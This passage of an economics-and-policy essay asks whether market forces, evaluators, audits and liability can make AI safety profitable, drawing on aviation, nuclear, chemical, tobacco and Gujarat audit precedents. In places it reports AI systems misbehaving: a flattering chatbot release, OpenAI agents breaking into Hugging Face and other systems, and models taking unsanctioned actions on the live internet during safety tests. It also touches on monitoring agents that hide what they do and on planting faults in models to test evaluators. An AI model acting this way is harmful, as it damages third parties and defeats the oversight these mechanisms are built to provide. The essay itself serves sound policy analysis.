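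Savage explains that airlines rarely advertise themselves as safer than their rivals because passengers can compare fares and legroom but not pilot training, and crashes are too rare to rank the major airlines by. A safer airline would have higher costs and no way to justify higher fares. An airline in financial trouble is tempted to cut maintenance, because the savings are immediate while any crash may be years away. Rose found that when an airline's operating margin increased by 5 percentage points, its fatal accident rate was more than 15% lower the following year. This link was strongest at small and medium-sized airlines and may not exist at the largest.

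Flying nevertheless became much safer. The risk of death on a US domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86, even as deregulated airlines competed harder on price. Better technology helped everywhere, but regulation also seems to have helped. After the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), tightened its requirements for small commuter airlines in the late 1970s, their passenger death rate fell by more than half.

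### The DC-10 and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft makers sell to airlines, which know far more about aircraft than passengers do. In May 1979 a McDonnell Douglas DC-10 crashed in Chicago and killed 273 people. The manufacturer lost about 10% of its market value in four days and another 10% when the FAA grounded every DC-10. Ten years later a DC-10 crashed at Sioux City, and early reports blamed the design of its hydraulics. This time the FAA did not ground the fleet, and the manufacturer's shares moved with the market. Rose suggests that in 1979 investors may have been reacting more to the regulator than to any damage to the company's reputation.

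Passengers soon forgot both accidents. After the Sioux City crash, about a third of the people who would normally have booked a DC-10 flight avoided one for two weeks. Within eight weeks, bookings were less than 10% below normal.

In the six years to January 2020, Boeing spent $43.4 billion buying back its own shares and $15.7 billion on research and development for commercial aircraft, according to *The forces behind Boeing's long descent* (Catchpole, 2020). In October 2018, one of its new 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. Less than two months later, the board approved another $20 billion of buybacks, and BloombergQuint reported that the shares rose 1.3% in after-hours trading. The shares reached a record $397 in early 2019, according to CGTN's *Boeing shares soar as strong China demand cools trade concerns*.

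On 10 March 2019, a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed, this time in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. TIME's *Boeing Stock Drops Most Since 9/11 After Second 737 Crash* (2019) reported that Boeing's shares fell by as much as 13% the next day. Fortune (2019) reported that the company had lost almost $27 billion in market value two days after the crash. Investors had apparently treated the first crash as bad luck, but two similar crashes within five months suggested a problem with the aircraft, and regulators around the world grounded it. By January 2020, the crisis had cost Boeing more than $9 billion.

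Even so, Boeing's share price at that point was about three times what it had been in February 2016. An investor or executive who sold at any time in between would have profited from the strategy that analysts now blamed for the crisis. Investors eventually punished Boeing, but too late to prevent the decisions that led to the crashes.

Investors were quicker to react in 2024, although nobody died. Cró, Moutinho and Martins (2025), in *Stock Market Reaction to the Recurring Incidents at Boeing*, studied eight events that year, starting with a panel that blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. These are the average abnormal returns:

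| | Three days around the event | Seven days around the event |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing | −3.7% | −6.3% |
| Airbus | +2.1% | +3.9% |
| Embraer | +2.5% | +3.6% |

The rivals' gains suggest that investors expected airlines to switch suppliers. But three of the events took place between 7 and 11 March, so their seven-day windows overlap almost completely and the averages include much of the same fall three times. Cró and colleagues adjusted their significance tests for this overlap, but that doesn't change the averages. The estimates for the other events are more informative, ranging from a loss of about 2% to a loss of 11% after the panel blew off.

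By 2024 Airbus had nearly 62% of the market for single-aisle aircraft (Cato Institute, 2024). Boeing still sells plenty of aircraft because airlines have only two large suppliers and must wait years for delivery from either. In July 2026 the 737 MAX became Boeing's best-selling plane ever (Werner, *737 Max Is Now Boeing's Best-Selling Plane Ever, Despite Crashes And Blowouts*, 2026), but Boeing still trailed Airbus in new orders (Chokshi, *Após crises sucessivas, a Boeing tenta virar a página*, 2026). The FAA didn't approve the smallest MAX until August 2026. *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate* (Digital Journal, 2026) attributes the long delay to requirements Congress imposed after the crashes.

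### Recalls and data breaches

The most encouraging early evidence came from recalls of cars and drugs. Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, found that shareholders lost much more than it cost to repair or destroy the faulty products. Their car sample covered 63 recalls between 1975 and 1981. Competitors' shares also fell, which would give an industry a reason to police its members. If these results were right, companies suffered a financial penalty for unsafe products even when no court imposed one.

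Three years later, Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) cast doubt on the car results in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*. They reclassified some of the data, kept only recalls with no other company news around the same time, and found little sign that recalls hurt either the car makers or their competitors. Consultants at NERA found a similar result for the toy maker Mattel. When it recalled several Chinese-made toys in 2007 amid heavy publicity, the effect on its market value was not statistically different from zero.

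Even a large loss may not deter a company that expects to avoid it. Suppose a car maker can save $50 million by using a cheaper part, and a recall would cost its shareholders $200 million. If the chance of a recall is 20%, the expected loss is only $40 million, so a manager who cares only about profit will use the cheaper part. An event study measures the $200 million loss rather than the $40 million expected loss, because it covers only the recalls that happened.

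Recalls may make cars safer even if investors ignore them. In *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert tracked 27 car makers from 1995 to 2011. Larger recalls were followed by fewer injuries and fewer recalls, partly because the cars became more reliable. US law requires manufacturers to recall cars with safety defects, so regulators deserve some of the credit.

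Data breaches are a closer comparison to AI, since software companies cause many of them and the victims often have no dealings with the company at fault. Event studies of breaches typically estimate a loss of around 1% of market value or less. For a company worth $10 billion, a 1% loss is $100 million. If its chance of a breach is 5% a year, a security programme that halved that chance would save shareholders an expected $2.5 million a year through the share price. That could pay for a few engineers but not for rebuilding the company's systems.

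In September 2017 the credit bureau Equifax disclosed a breach affecting about 147 million Americans, and its shares fell by far more than 1%, losing roughly a third of their value in little over a week. They recovered within about two years. Equifax mostly sells credit reports to lenders, so most of the people whose data it lost were not its customers and could not take their business elsewhere. A 2019 settlement cost the company at least $575 million. The law, rather than the share price, also set a minimum for its security spending of $1 billion over five years.

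### Nuclear operators and chemical companies

Accidents sometimes threaten a whole industry, which gives its members a reason to watch one another. US nuclear operators and chemical companies both tried this, with very different results.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died, but the accident halted the nuclear industry's expansion. The industry's operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year because they recognized that any one operator's conduct affected all the rest, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. INPO now has about 300 staff and 60 more on loan from the industry (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*).

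INPO's inspection teams include experienced people from other plants, who know where problems tend to be. They give each plant a numerical grade and report privately to its chief executive. If the plant doesn't improve, INPO can take the matter to the company's board. A presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes cases in which pressure led to leadership changes and even shutdowns. Some members challenged INPO's authority in its first five years, and senior executives responded by giving it more authority. Ellis, a former head of INPO, credits its success partly to chief executives' involvement and to the effect of its grades on insurance rates.

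The operators also share the cost of a disaster. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if the damages from an accident exceed a plant's own insurance, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute by paying "retrospective premiums". Devanney, a fierce critic of the NRC, argues that this made the plants one another's insurers. He adds that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance.

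Much of this safety work paid for itself. Recovering from an emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, an INPO executive said in E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, and well-run plants have fewer of them. A reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, and Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that a year after Three Mile Island, US reactors produced about 60% of their maximum output, compared with more than 90% by the late 2000s. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor, the difference is about 2.6 million megawatt-hours a year, worth about $105 million at an illustrative price of $40 per megawatt-hour. INPO wasn't responsible for all of the increase, because operators also learned to refuel faster and many plants changed hands.

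INPO also had a regulator behind it. For years INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little response. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left.

Chemical companies had the same reason to cooperate. After a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the public distrusted the whole industry. *Voluntary Codes*, edited by Kernaghan Webb, quotes the head of the Canadian industry association, who feared that if a paint company made a mistake, "we will all be tarred by the same brush." According to Nash, trade associations adopt environmental codes mainly in industries that people consider unsafe or untrustworthy. The US association launched its code, Responsible Care, in 1989.

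Responsible Care at first had no outside inspectors and no penalties for members that ignored it. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used factories' reports of their toxic releases to compare members with other chemical companies, and found that members reduced their pollution more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

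A company with a poor record gains most from a reputable label, so such companies may have been keener to join. The programme might therefore have attracted companies that were improving slowly, without causing the slowness. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses this problem along with free riding, in which a member benefits from the industry's better image but leaves the work to others. Cunningham (1994) had already identified similar weaknesses in *Policing Pollution*. In several versions of a later analysis comparing plants, the toxicity of members' air pollution per unit of output rose by 7% to 9% relative to that of non-members.

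The Duke Chronicle (2002) reported that the association later added a security programme with compulsory outside checks. In the same article, Lenox said the chemical industry as a whole had been getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

Besides sanctions, the two industries differed in how many companies they had and how much those companies competed. INPO had only a few dozen members to inspect, and in 1979 most of them were local monopolies that lost nothing by teaching one another. Chemical companies were far more numerous and competed for customers.

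### When hiding the harm paid

Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, lists tobacco, asbestos, opioids, leaded petrol, oil spills and PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, among the harms that companies have sold or caused for profit. He calls it nonsense to describe shareholders, as corporate law scholars often do, as "residual claimants" who profit only after the company has met every other legitimate claim. Companies pay dividends every year, so shareholders often get back more than they invested long before anyone adds up the damage, and nobody asks them to return the money.

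Cigarettes are the clearest example of a dangerous product that made money for investors. In 1954 the main American manufacturers promised in newspaper advertisements to look into the health effects of smoking. They then spent decades disputing the evidence that it caused cancer, including evidence from their own laboratories. In 1998 they agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years, and in 2006 a federal judge found that they had conspired to deceive the public. But between 1957 and 2003 Philip Morris returned almost 20% a year to its shareholders, compared with about 11% for the S&P 500.

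Delay explains much of this. At an interest rate of 8% a year, a dollar of damages due in 40 years costs a company less than five cents today. A profit-maximising manager would therefore accept $20 of damages then in exchange for a dollar of profit now. Smokers were loyal repeat customers, but they fell ill decades after starting and could rarely prove that one company's cigarettes were responsible.

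A shared reputation encourages safety only if the companies expect the public to find out about failures. Nuclear operators could not have concealed another meltdown, so they had to prevent one. Cigarette companies also shared a reputation, but they protected it by jointly denying that smoking was harmful.

Strine compares companies in a badly regulated market to footballers in a badly refereed match, where by the second half even the cleanest players are committing fouls to survive. He doesn't expect AI developers to behave better than other companies, and he would make them liable for harm without proof of fault, at least at first. The examples he lists are all failures, so they can't show how often new technologies turn out this way.

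### What AI has and what it lacks

Five conditions help to explain where safety paid. The entries for AI are judgments about the industry in late 2026:

| | Airliners | US nuclear plants | Cigarettes | Faults in AI products | AI catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures soon become visible | Yes | Yes | No | Usually | Perhaps too late |
| People can trace the cause | Usually | Yes | Rarely | Usually | Uncertain |
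| Customers can punish the company | Weakly | No | Weakly | Yes | Little reason to |
| Companies share a reputation | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| A regulator can stop the activity | Yes | Yes | No | Sometimes | Not in the US |

Customers did less to make safety profitable than supporters of the proposal might hope. Households could not choose between nuclear plants, and airline passengers soon forgot about crashes. In both industries, safety was profitable largely because an unsafe aircraft or reactor might stop earning money, either because it failed or because a regulator ordered it out of service.

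AI developers face stronger market pressure than Boeing to fix ordinary product faults, because a customer can change chatbots in minutes, while an airline that cancels an order may wait years for another aircraft. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of ChatGPT within days of users complaining. But some faults cause harm slowly, as smoking does. If talking to a flattering AI gradually makes people less satisfied with their friends, few of them will realize that the AI is the cause.

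A catastrophe could also be hard to trace to a particular model. If someone made a weapon with a model's help, investigators might never learn which one, especially if the attacker ran a freely downloadable model on a private computer. Mandatory records of how people use the most capable models would help, but businesses have already objected to Anthropic keeping such records.

Like nuclear operators, frontier developers share a reputation and are few enough to inspect one another, but they compete much more directly. An engineer from Google who spent two weeks inspecting OpenAI's unreleased models would learn things worth billions of dollars to Google. The independent evaluators that Anthropic has agreed to host would partly avoid this problem. To have INPO's influence, the evaluators would also need to give grades that affected a developer's insurance premiums, and have a regulator to turn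 to when the developer ignored them.

No US agency can yet order a frontier model out of use, as the FAA did when it grounded the DC-10. The attacks by OpenAI's agents on other companies' systems in the summer of 2026 were somewhat like the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a frightening failure that killed nobody. Nuclear operators at the time had to satisfy a regulator that could close their plants, but OpenAI could go on selling its models, and its customers kept buying them.

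## Can selling safety be a business of its own?

A company can make money from AI safety without building a frontier model. It can sell testing, monitoring or security to the developers, or to the many more businesses that use their models. Ralston founded the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund to invest in such companies. He cites cybersecurity as a precedent, describing it as a $300 billion industry. He thinks it made the internet economy possible, because companies can only grow if users, partners and regulators trust their systems.

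Cybersecurity is a good precedent for selling protection to the people who need it, but a weaker one for protecting everyone else. Equifax could have bought almost any security product before its 2017 breach, but it had less commercial reason to protect people who weren't its customers.

### Capital, feedback and distribution

BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, made the fullest case for safety start-ups in a 2026 essay. It begins with the estimated $190 billion that venture capitalists invested in AI in 2025. One young company, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million in a single round, about as much as some of the largest AI safety grantmakers give away in a year. An older essay from the research organisation Apart, *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it*, compared $67 billion of yearly investment in AI development with $250 million for safety. That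 ratio of nearly 270 to 1 exaggerates the gap, because much of the $67 billion already paid for reliability, security and monitoring. A reader pointed this out, and Apart's side conceded the point in reply.

Customers also provide feedback. A start-up finds out fairly quickly if nobody wants its product, whereas a researcher who only has to persuade grantmakers can spend years on the wrong problem.

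The remaining advantage is distribution, since an executive who has never thought about AI risk can still approve a monitoring tool as an ordinary purchase. BlueDot Impact compares an AI system to a card payment, which passes through a shop's terminal, a payment processor, a card network and a bank. Each can stop a fraud, and it would be odd to leave the whole job to the bank. A request to an AI model similarly passes through several companies' software, so a start-up can add a safeguard without help from the model's developer. Once a safeguard is on sale, governments can also require companies to use it.

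Three companies give an idea of the range:

- **Alice**, an Israeli company formerly called ActiveFence, spent eight years cataloguing the worst material on the internet. It now tries to make models misbehave before their developers release them, and its clients include Anthropic, Google and Cohere. It also sells simulated attacks to businesses that want to find data leaks in the AI systems they already use. Dina (2026), in *Schwartz*, reports that Alice raised $140 million in August, which brought its total to $280 million. Estimates of its value run from $700 million to nearly $1 billion.
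- **Apollo Research** tests frontier developers' models for deception and other signs that they might escape control. It also sells Watcher, which monitors coding agents as they work and lets a business see what all of its agents are doing, according to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026).
- **Sequent**, in London, has a tool that searches for mathematical proofs that a piece of software obeys its safety rules. It raised $2.2 million in November from backers including the investment firm of Jaan Tallinn, who led an early funding round for Anthropic, as Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*.

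Others sell tools for looking inside models (Goodfire) or proof of where in the world a model is running (Lucid Computing, one of Ralston's investments). These funding rounds are evidence of what investors expect to earn, which may differ greatly from what customers pay today.

### Objections to safety start-ups

Buyers pay to avoid their own losses. A bank will buy a monitoring tool that costs $1 million a year if it prevents $3 million of expected losses from faulty AI agents. The bank has no commercial reason to buy a tool at the same price that would prevent $100 million of expected harm to strangers but save the bank only $50,000. A start-up that listens to its customers will build the first tool, so the customer feedback that BlueDot Impact values can lead a company away from work on catastrophic risk.

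BlueDot Impact accepts that markets are "terrible at pricing safety," and Ralston would leave the most serious dangers to public investment and international cooperation. The best counterargument is that some tools both meet a commercial need and reduce those dangers. For example, software that stops an agent from deleting a customer's files might also catch one trying to evade its developer's control. But few customers would pay extra for a monitor that could catch an agent hiding what it does.

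Another worry is that better safety tools will speed up the use of AI. Ralston expects safety companies to enable wider adoption and counts this as a benefit, but accidents could increase if use grows faster than the risk per use falls. If a tool halves the chance of an accident each time a company uses an agent, and companies then use agents three times as much, the expected number of accidents rises by half. Supporters of start-ups can answer that developers race for money and national advantage, and would do so with or without these tools. That seems right for developers, but it is less convincing for a hospital, which may be waiting for good monitoring before it gives an agent access to patients' records.

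Investors may also pull a company away from its purpose. Apart's essay advises founders to take outside money late, keep control, and remember that "investors invest for profit." BlueDot Impact expects many safety start-ups to drift into making AI more capable, but it argues that researchers who live on grants also have bad incentives, such as pressure to chase prestigious publications, and that drifting away from a bad idea is an improvement. This argument works when sales measure what matters. But a company can't tell from its sales whether it has made a catastrophe less likely, so its founders and investors wouldn't know if it had drifted in the wrong direction.

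Apollo Research is an early test of whether selling safety can be a business. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, citing fast-growing demand for its research and evaluations. Apollo Research (2026) said it was setting up a separate product team and new governance mechanisms to protect its mission. Those mechanisms will matter most if the product earns much more than the evaluations.

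Another problem is that a company testing models for their developers depends on the companies it judges. If Anthropic disliked Alice's findings, it could hire another tester.

### When the audited company pays the auditor

Suppose an auditor finds a serious fault at a client that should bring it $1 million of profit over the next few years. If it reports the fault, it loses the client. If it hides the fault, it keeps the client but runs some risk that the truth will come out and cost it money, contracts or its licence. An auditor that cares only about profit will hide the fault if

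V > q × L

where V is the future profit from the client, q is the chance of exposure and L is the loss if that happens. With V at $1 million and q at 5%, only a loss of more than $20 million would keep the auditor honest. If inspections raise q to 20%, $5 million is enough. If somebody else chooses the auditor and sets its fee, V falls to almost nothing, and a small penalty will do.

Reputation is supposed to keep L high. The credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay, had long-established reputations and few competitors. The companies selling the bonds chose and paid the agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their top grades to many securities built from risky American mortgages, which then lost much of their value.

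*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies that point to biased reporting by credit rating agencies. Griffin and Tang compared how two teams at one agency assessed collateralised debt obligations (bundles of loans sold to investors). The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business side, and the difference between their judgments predicted later downgrades. The agency apparently had better information than the ratings it sold reflected. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors, gave to the same companies. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

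Reforms since then have mostly kept the basic arrangement. An agreement with New York's attorney general in 2008 made issuers pay the agencies up front, and US law restricts the other services that auditors and rating agencies can sell to the companies they judge. (A similar rule for AI might stop Apollo Research from selling Watcher to a developer whose models it evaluates.) Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives, so they tested one.

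### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits in each of three seasons, measures the pollution and sends a report to the state regulator. The factories chose and paid their own auditors, although auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, when a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

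With the regulator's help, the researchers took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half for a new system, which ran through 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough for the work and a modest profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
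4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the researchers also sent engineers to plants under the old system, so they could compare both sets of auditors with the truth. For particulates, a common air pollutant, the old auditors reported only 7% of plants above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59% above it. The old auditors had a habit of reporting figures slightly below the limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean. This is the share of particulate readings that fell between 75% and 100% of the limit:

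| | Auditors' readings | Engineers' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest auditors.

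Six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a 28% reduction according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Much of the average difference came from a few very dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

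The dirtiest plants cut their pollution, but the share of plants within the legal limit hardly changed. Honest reports changed behaviour where they were likely to lead to a severe penalty, which probably explains the difference. When the regulator found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off utilities. For plants less than 50% over the limit, the figure was under 10%.

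The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests the pay had its own effect. The researchers also warn that two years may be too short a test, since the engineers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. They tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 of benefits. Gujarat adopted much of it in January 2015. According to IGC's *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution*, the state now assigns auditors at random, has ended negotiation over fees, and has independent staff check reports. Software makes the assignments, so regulators can't steer a friendly auditor to a plant either.

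### How AI evaluators work in 2026

AI evaluation looks more like Gujarat's old system than its new one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only a few hundred people work full time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. Philanthropists and developers provide most of the money, while governments fund their own institutes. Developers take part voluntarily and negotiate each contract in private, including how much the evaluator can see and publish. The European Union's code of practice requires signatories to get external evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators, but signing is voluntary, and Meta had declined to sign when the paper appeared.

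Brundage and colleagues point out that an evaluator that takes no money can still feel pressure to soften its findings, because it needs the developer's cooperation to get access to the next model. In the inequality above, V can be access instead of profit. Many of them work for organisations that would gain from more auditing, but here they are admitting a weakness in their own field.

Anthropic's new arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, goes further than most. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to its own employees', and METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the companies they assess or depend on them financially. It also names SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. But EconoTimes'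 *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has six people and that Anthropic can still require METR to remove some sensitive findings.

This access addresses a weakness that remained even in Gujarat's new system. Auditors there arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could make sure its filters were running that day. A developer that shows evaluators only a finished model has a similar opportunity, though it may not take it. Apollo Research argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development.

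Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too small, Anthropic can withdraw its access at will, and the two organisations are too close socially. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges thinks an accountant in that position would probably have to step aside. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, notes that other critics attack some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about catastrophic risk from AI. People who suspect evaluators of being too soft and people who suspect them of being too alarmist could both object to a developer choosing its own evaluator.

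### Designing an AI audit market

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, experiment | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | A random draw | Usually the developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | Donors, developers and governments |
| Who checks the auditor | The regulator, rarely | Independent engineers | Nobody routinely |
| What a bad report can lead to | Closure, though the regulator seldom acted on audits | Closure, mainly for the worst polluters | In the US, mostly bad publicity |

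An AI audit market on the Gujarat model would first take the choice of auditor away from the developer. A yearly lottery would waste effort, because an evaluator needs months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for cases like this. A public body could draw an evaluator for each developer from a list of qualified evaluators without conflicts of interest, and rotate them perhaps every three years. This would require more such evaluators than there are now. An evaluator with only four possible clients also has much more to lose by offending one than a Gujarat auditor did with fifteen.

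The money could come from a levy on developers. A levy of 0.1% on Anthropic's revenue would have raised $17 million in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 million a year at that rate. The UK's AI Security Institute, one of the largest evaluators in the world, has annual funding of £66 million. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a pooled fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, would help to start. Pooling would stop a single developer from punishing its evaluator by withholding a fee. But if the association also controlled who received the money, evaluators would have reason to please developers as a group. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one way of paying evaluators, because there is little evidence about the alternatives, but they consider it promising to have evaluators paid by insurers, who lose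 money if they misjudge a risk.

AI auditors would be harder to check than those in Gujarat, because competent teams may reasonably disagree about whether a model is deceptive, whereas competent engineers measuring the same chimney should get similar numbers. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme by Rahman that may suit AI better, in which the person who hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A public body could train a hidden fault into a copy of a model and give that copy to the evaluator along with the real ones. It could then base part of evaluators' pay on how many planted faults they found, with a deduction for false alarms. This would test only whether evaluators can find the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant. Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation,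 modelled on the body that has overseen the auditors of US public companies since 2002.

The scheme would need a law that lets a regulator stop a developer from using or selling a model after a bad enough report, since the Gujarat plants responded mainly where they faced severe penalties. The law would also have to make participation compulsory. Otherwise only careful developers would pay for audits, and a developer could leave whenever it was assigned a strict evaluator, which would in effect let it choose its own.

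## Can liability and insurance make safety the profitable choice?

When an AI model harms people who aren't the developer's customers, they can't take their business elsewhere, but they can sue. Liability law lets victims recover their losses from whoever caused them, so a profit-maximising developer bears more of the cost of harm and spends more on safety.

Business customers often sign away much of this right. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, reports that OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability to a business at what the business paid in the previous twelve months, and that other developers offer similar terms. A company that pays $1 million a year and loses $20 million through a faulty model could recover only 5% of its loss. The main exception is that developers protect customers against intellectual property claims.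 People outside the contract haven't agreed to this limit, but they have to win in court.

### Negligence and strict liability

A victim suing for negligence must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Strict liability removes the first requirement, so the developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

In the simple model of one developer and one accident, society does best when the developer spends $9 million on safety, which leaves $10 million of expected harm. If courts knew this and treated any lower spending as careless, both strict liability and negligence would lead the developer to spend $9 million. Under strict liability it would also pay for the remaining $10 million of harm, for a total of $19 million. Under negligence it would pay only the $9 million. Suppose the product would earn $15 million before these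 costs and benefit nobody else. Under negligence, the developer would release it and make $6 million, even though the safety spending and expected harm together exceed what the product earns.

Courts are unlikely to know the right amount of care for a technology that changes every few months, and a developer can often defend itself by showing that it did what its competitors do. Strict liability leaves the developer to decide how much care to take, and the developer knows most about its own models. The usual objection is that a developer earns only part of the value of a useful model, so making it pay for all the harm could keep worthwhile products off the market. This objection is stronger for ordinary chatbots than for models that could help someone start a pandemic.

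Whether and how either rule applies to AI is unsettled, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026). Florida's attorney general has brought the first lawsuit by a state against OpenAI and Altman, as Rinkerman notes in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*. But many harms never show up in court. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compares recorded AI incidents with US federal court opinions. Safety failures and limitations of AI systems made up 26% of the incidents, and disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale another 8.5%, yet neither category had a clear counterpart in the opinions. Federal opinions leave out most settlements and state cases, so the gap between incidents and legal action may be smaller than this comparison suggests.

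### When the harm is larger than the company

Courts can't make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a firm worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion. Even if every victim sues and wins, the firm expects to pay at most 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion, which is 10% of the expected harm. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when it can't pay for the harm it might cause. Such a firm has too little reason to prevent that harm.

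The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) and showed that strict liability and negligence affect such firms differently. Suppose a precaution would halve the firm's risk to 0.5%. This is the most that it would be worth spending on the precaution:

| | Highest worthwhile cost |
|---|---|
| For society | $5 billion |
| For the firm, if negligence law requires the precaution | $1 billion |
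| For the firm under strict liability | $0.5 billion |

Taking the precaution only halves what the firm expects to pay under strict liability, but it eliminates that payment under negligence, because a firm that has taken the required care owes nothing. Negligence can therefore give a judgment-proof firm a stronger incentive to take the precaution, as long as a court or legislature can specify it in advance.

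Judgment-proof firms also have a reason to prefer rare, enormous disasters to smaller, more likely ones. A 10% risk of $100 billion in harm and a 1% risk of $1 trillion in harm both have an expected harm of $10 billion. But a firm that can pay at most $100 billion would expect to pay $10 billion in the first case and $1 billion in the second, so it would gain by reducing the risk of the smaller disaster at the expense of increasing the risk of the larger one.

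Anthropic is worth about $1 trillion, ten times as much as the firm in the example, but it could still cause more harm than it could pay for. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States alone $16 trillion. Anthropic's market value would cover about 6% of that. Most of its value comes from the future profits investors expect, and they would stop expecting those profits if the company caused a pandemic.

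### Damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts award punitive damages for the risk of a catastrophe when a developer causes a small accident that could easily have been one.

In the example, the firm expects to pay $1 billion of the $10 billion in expected harm, which leaves $9 billion uncovered. Suppose the same flaw has a 20% chance of causing only a minor accident. A court could make up the difference by charging $9 billion / 0.2, or $45 billion, when the minor accident happens. The firm could pay that and survive. If the chance were only 5%, the charge would have to be $180 billion, which the firm doesn't have. The proposal therefore works only if near misses are fairly common.

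The events of summer 2026 suggest that they may be. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, the two companies had no contract with each other. Hugging Face asked for a full log of what the models had done and $100 million of computing for community defences. OpenAI had not agreed when Allen's paper appeared in September. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. Ordinary damages for such incidents would be small, but under Weil's proposal a court would consider how likely it was that the same failure could have caused far greater harm.

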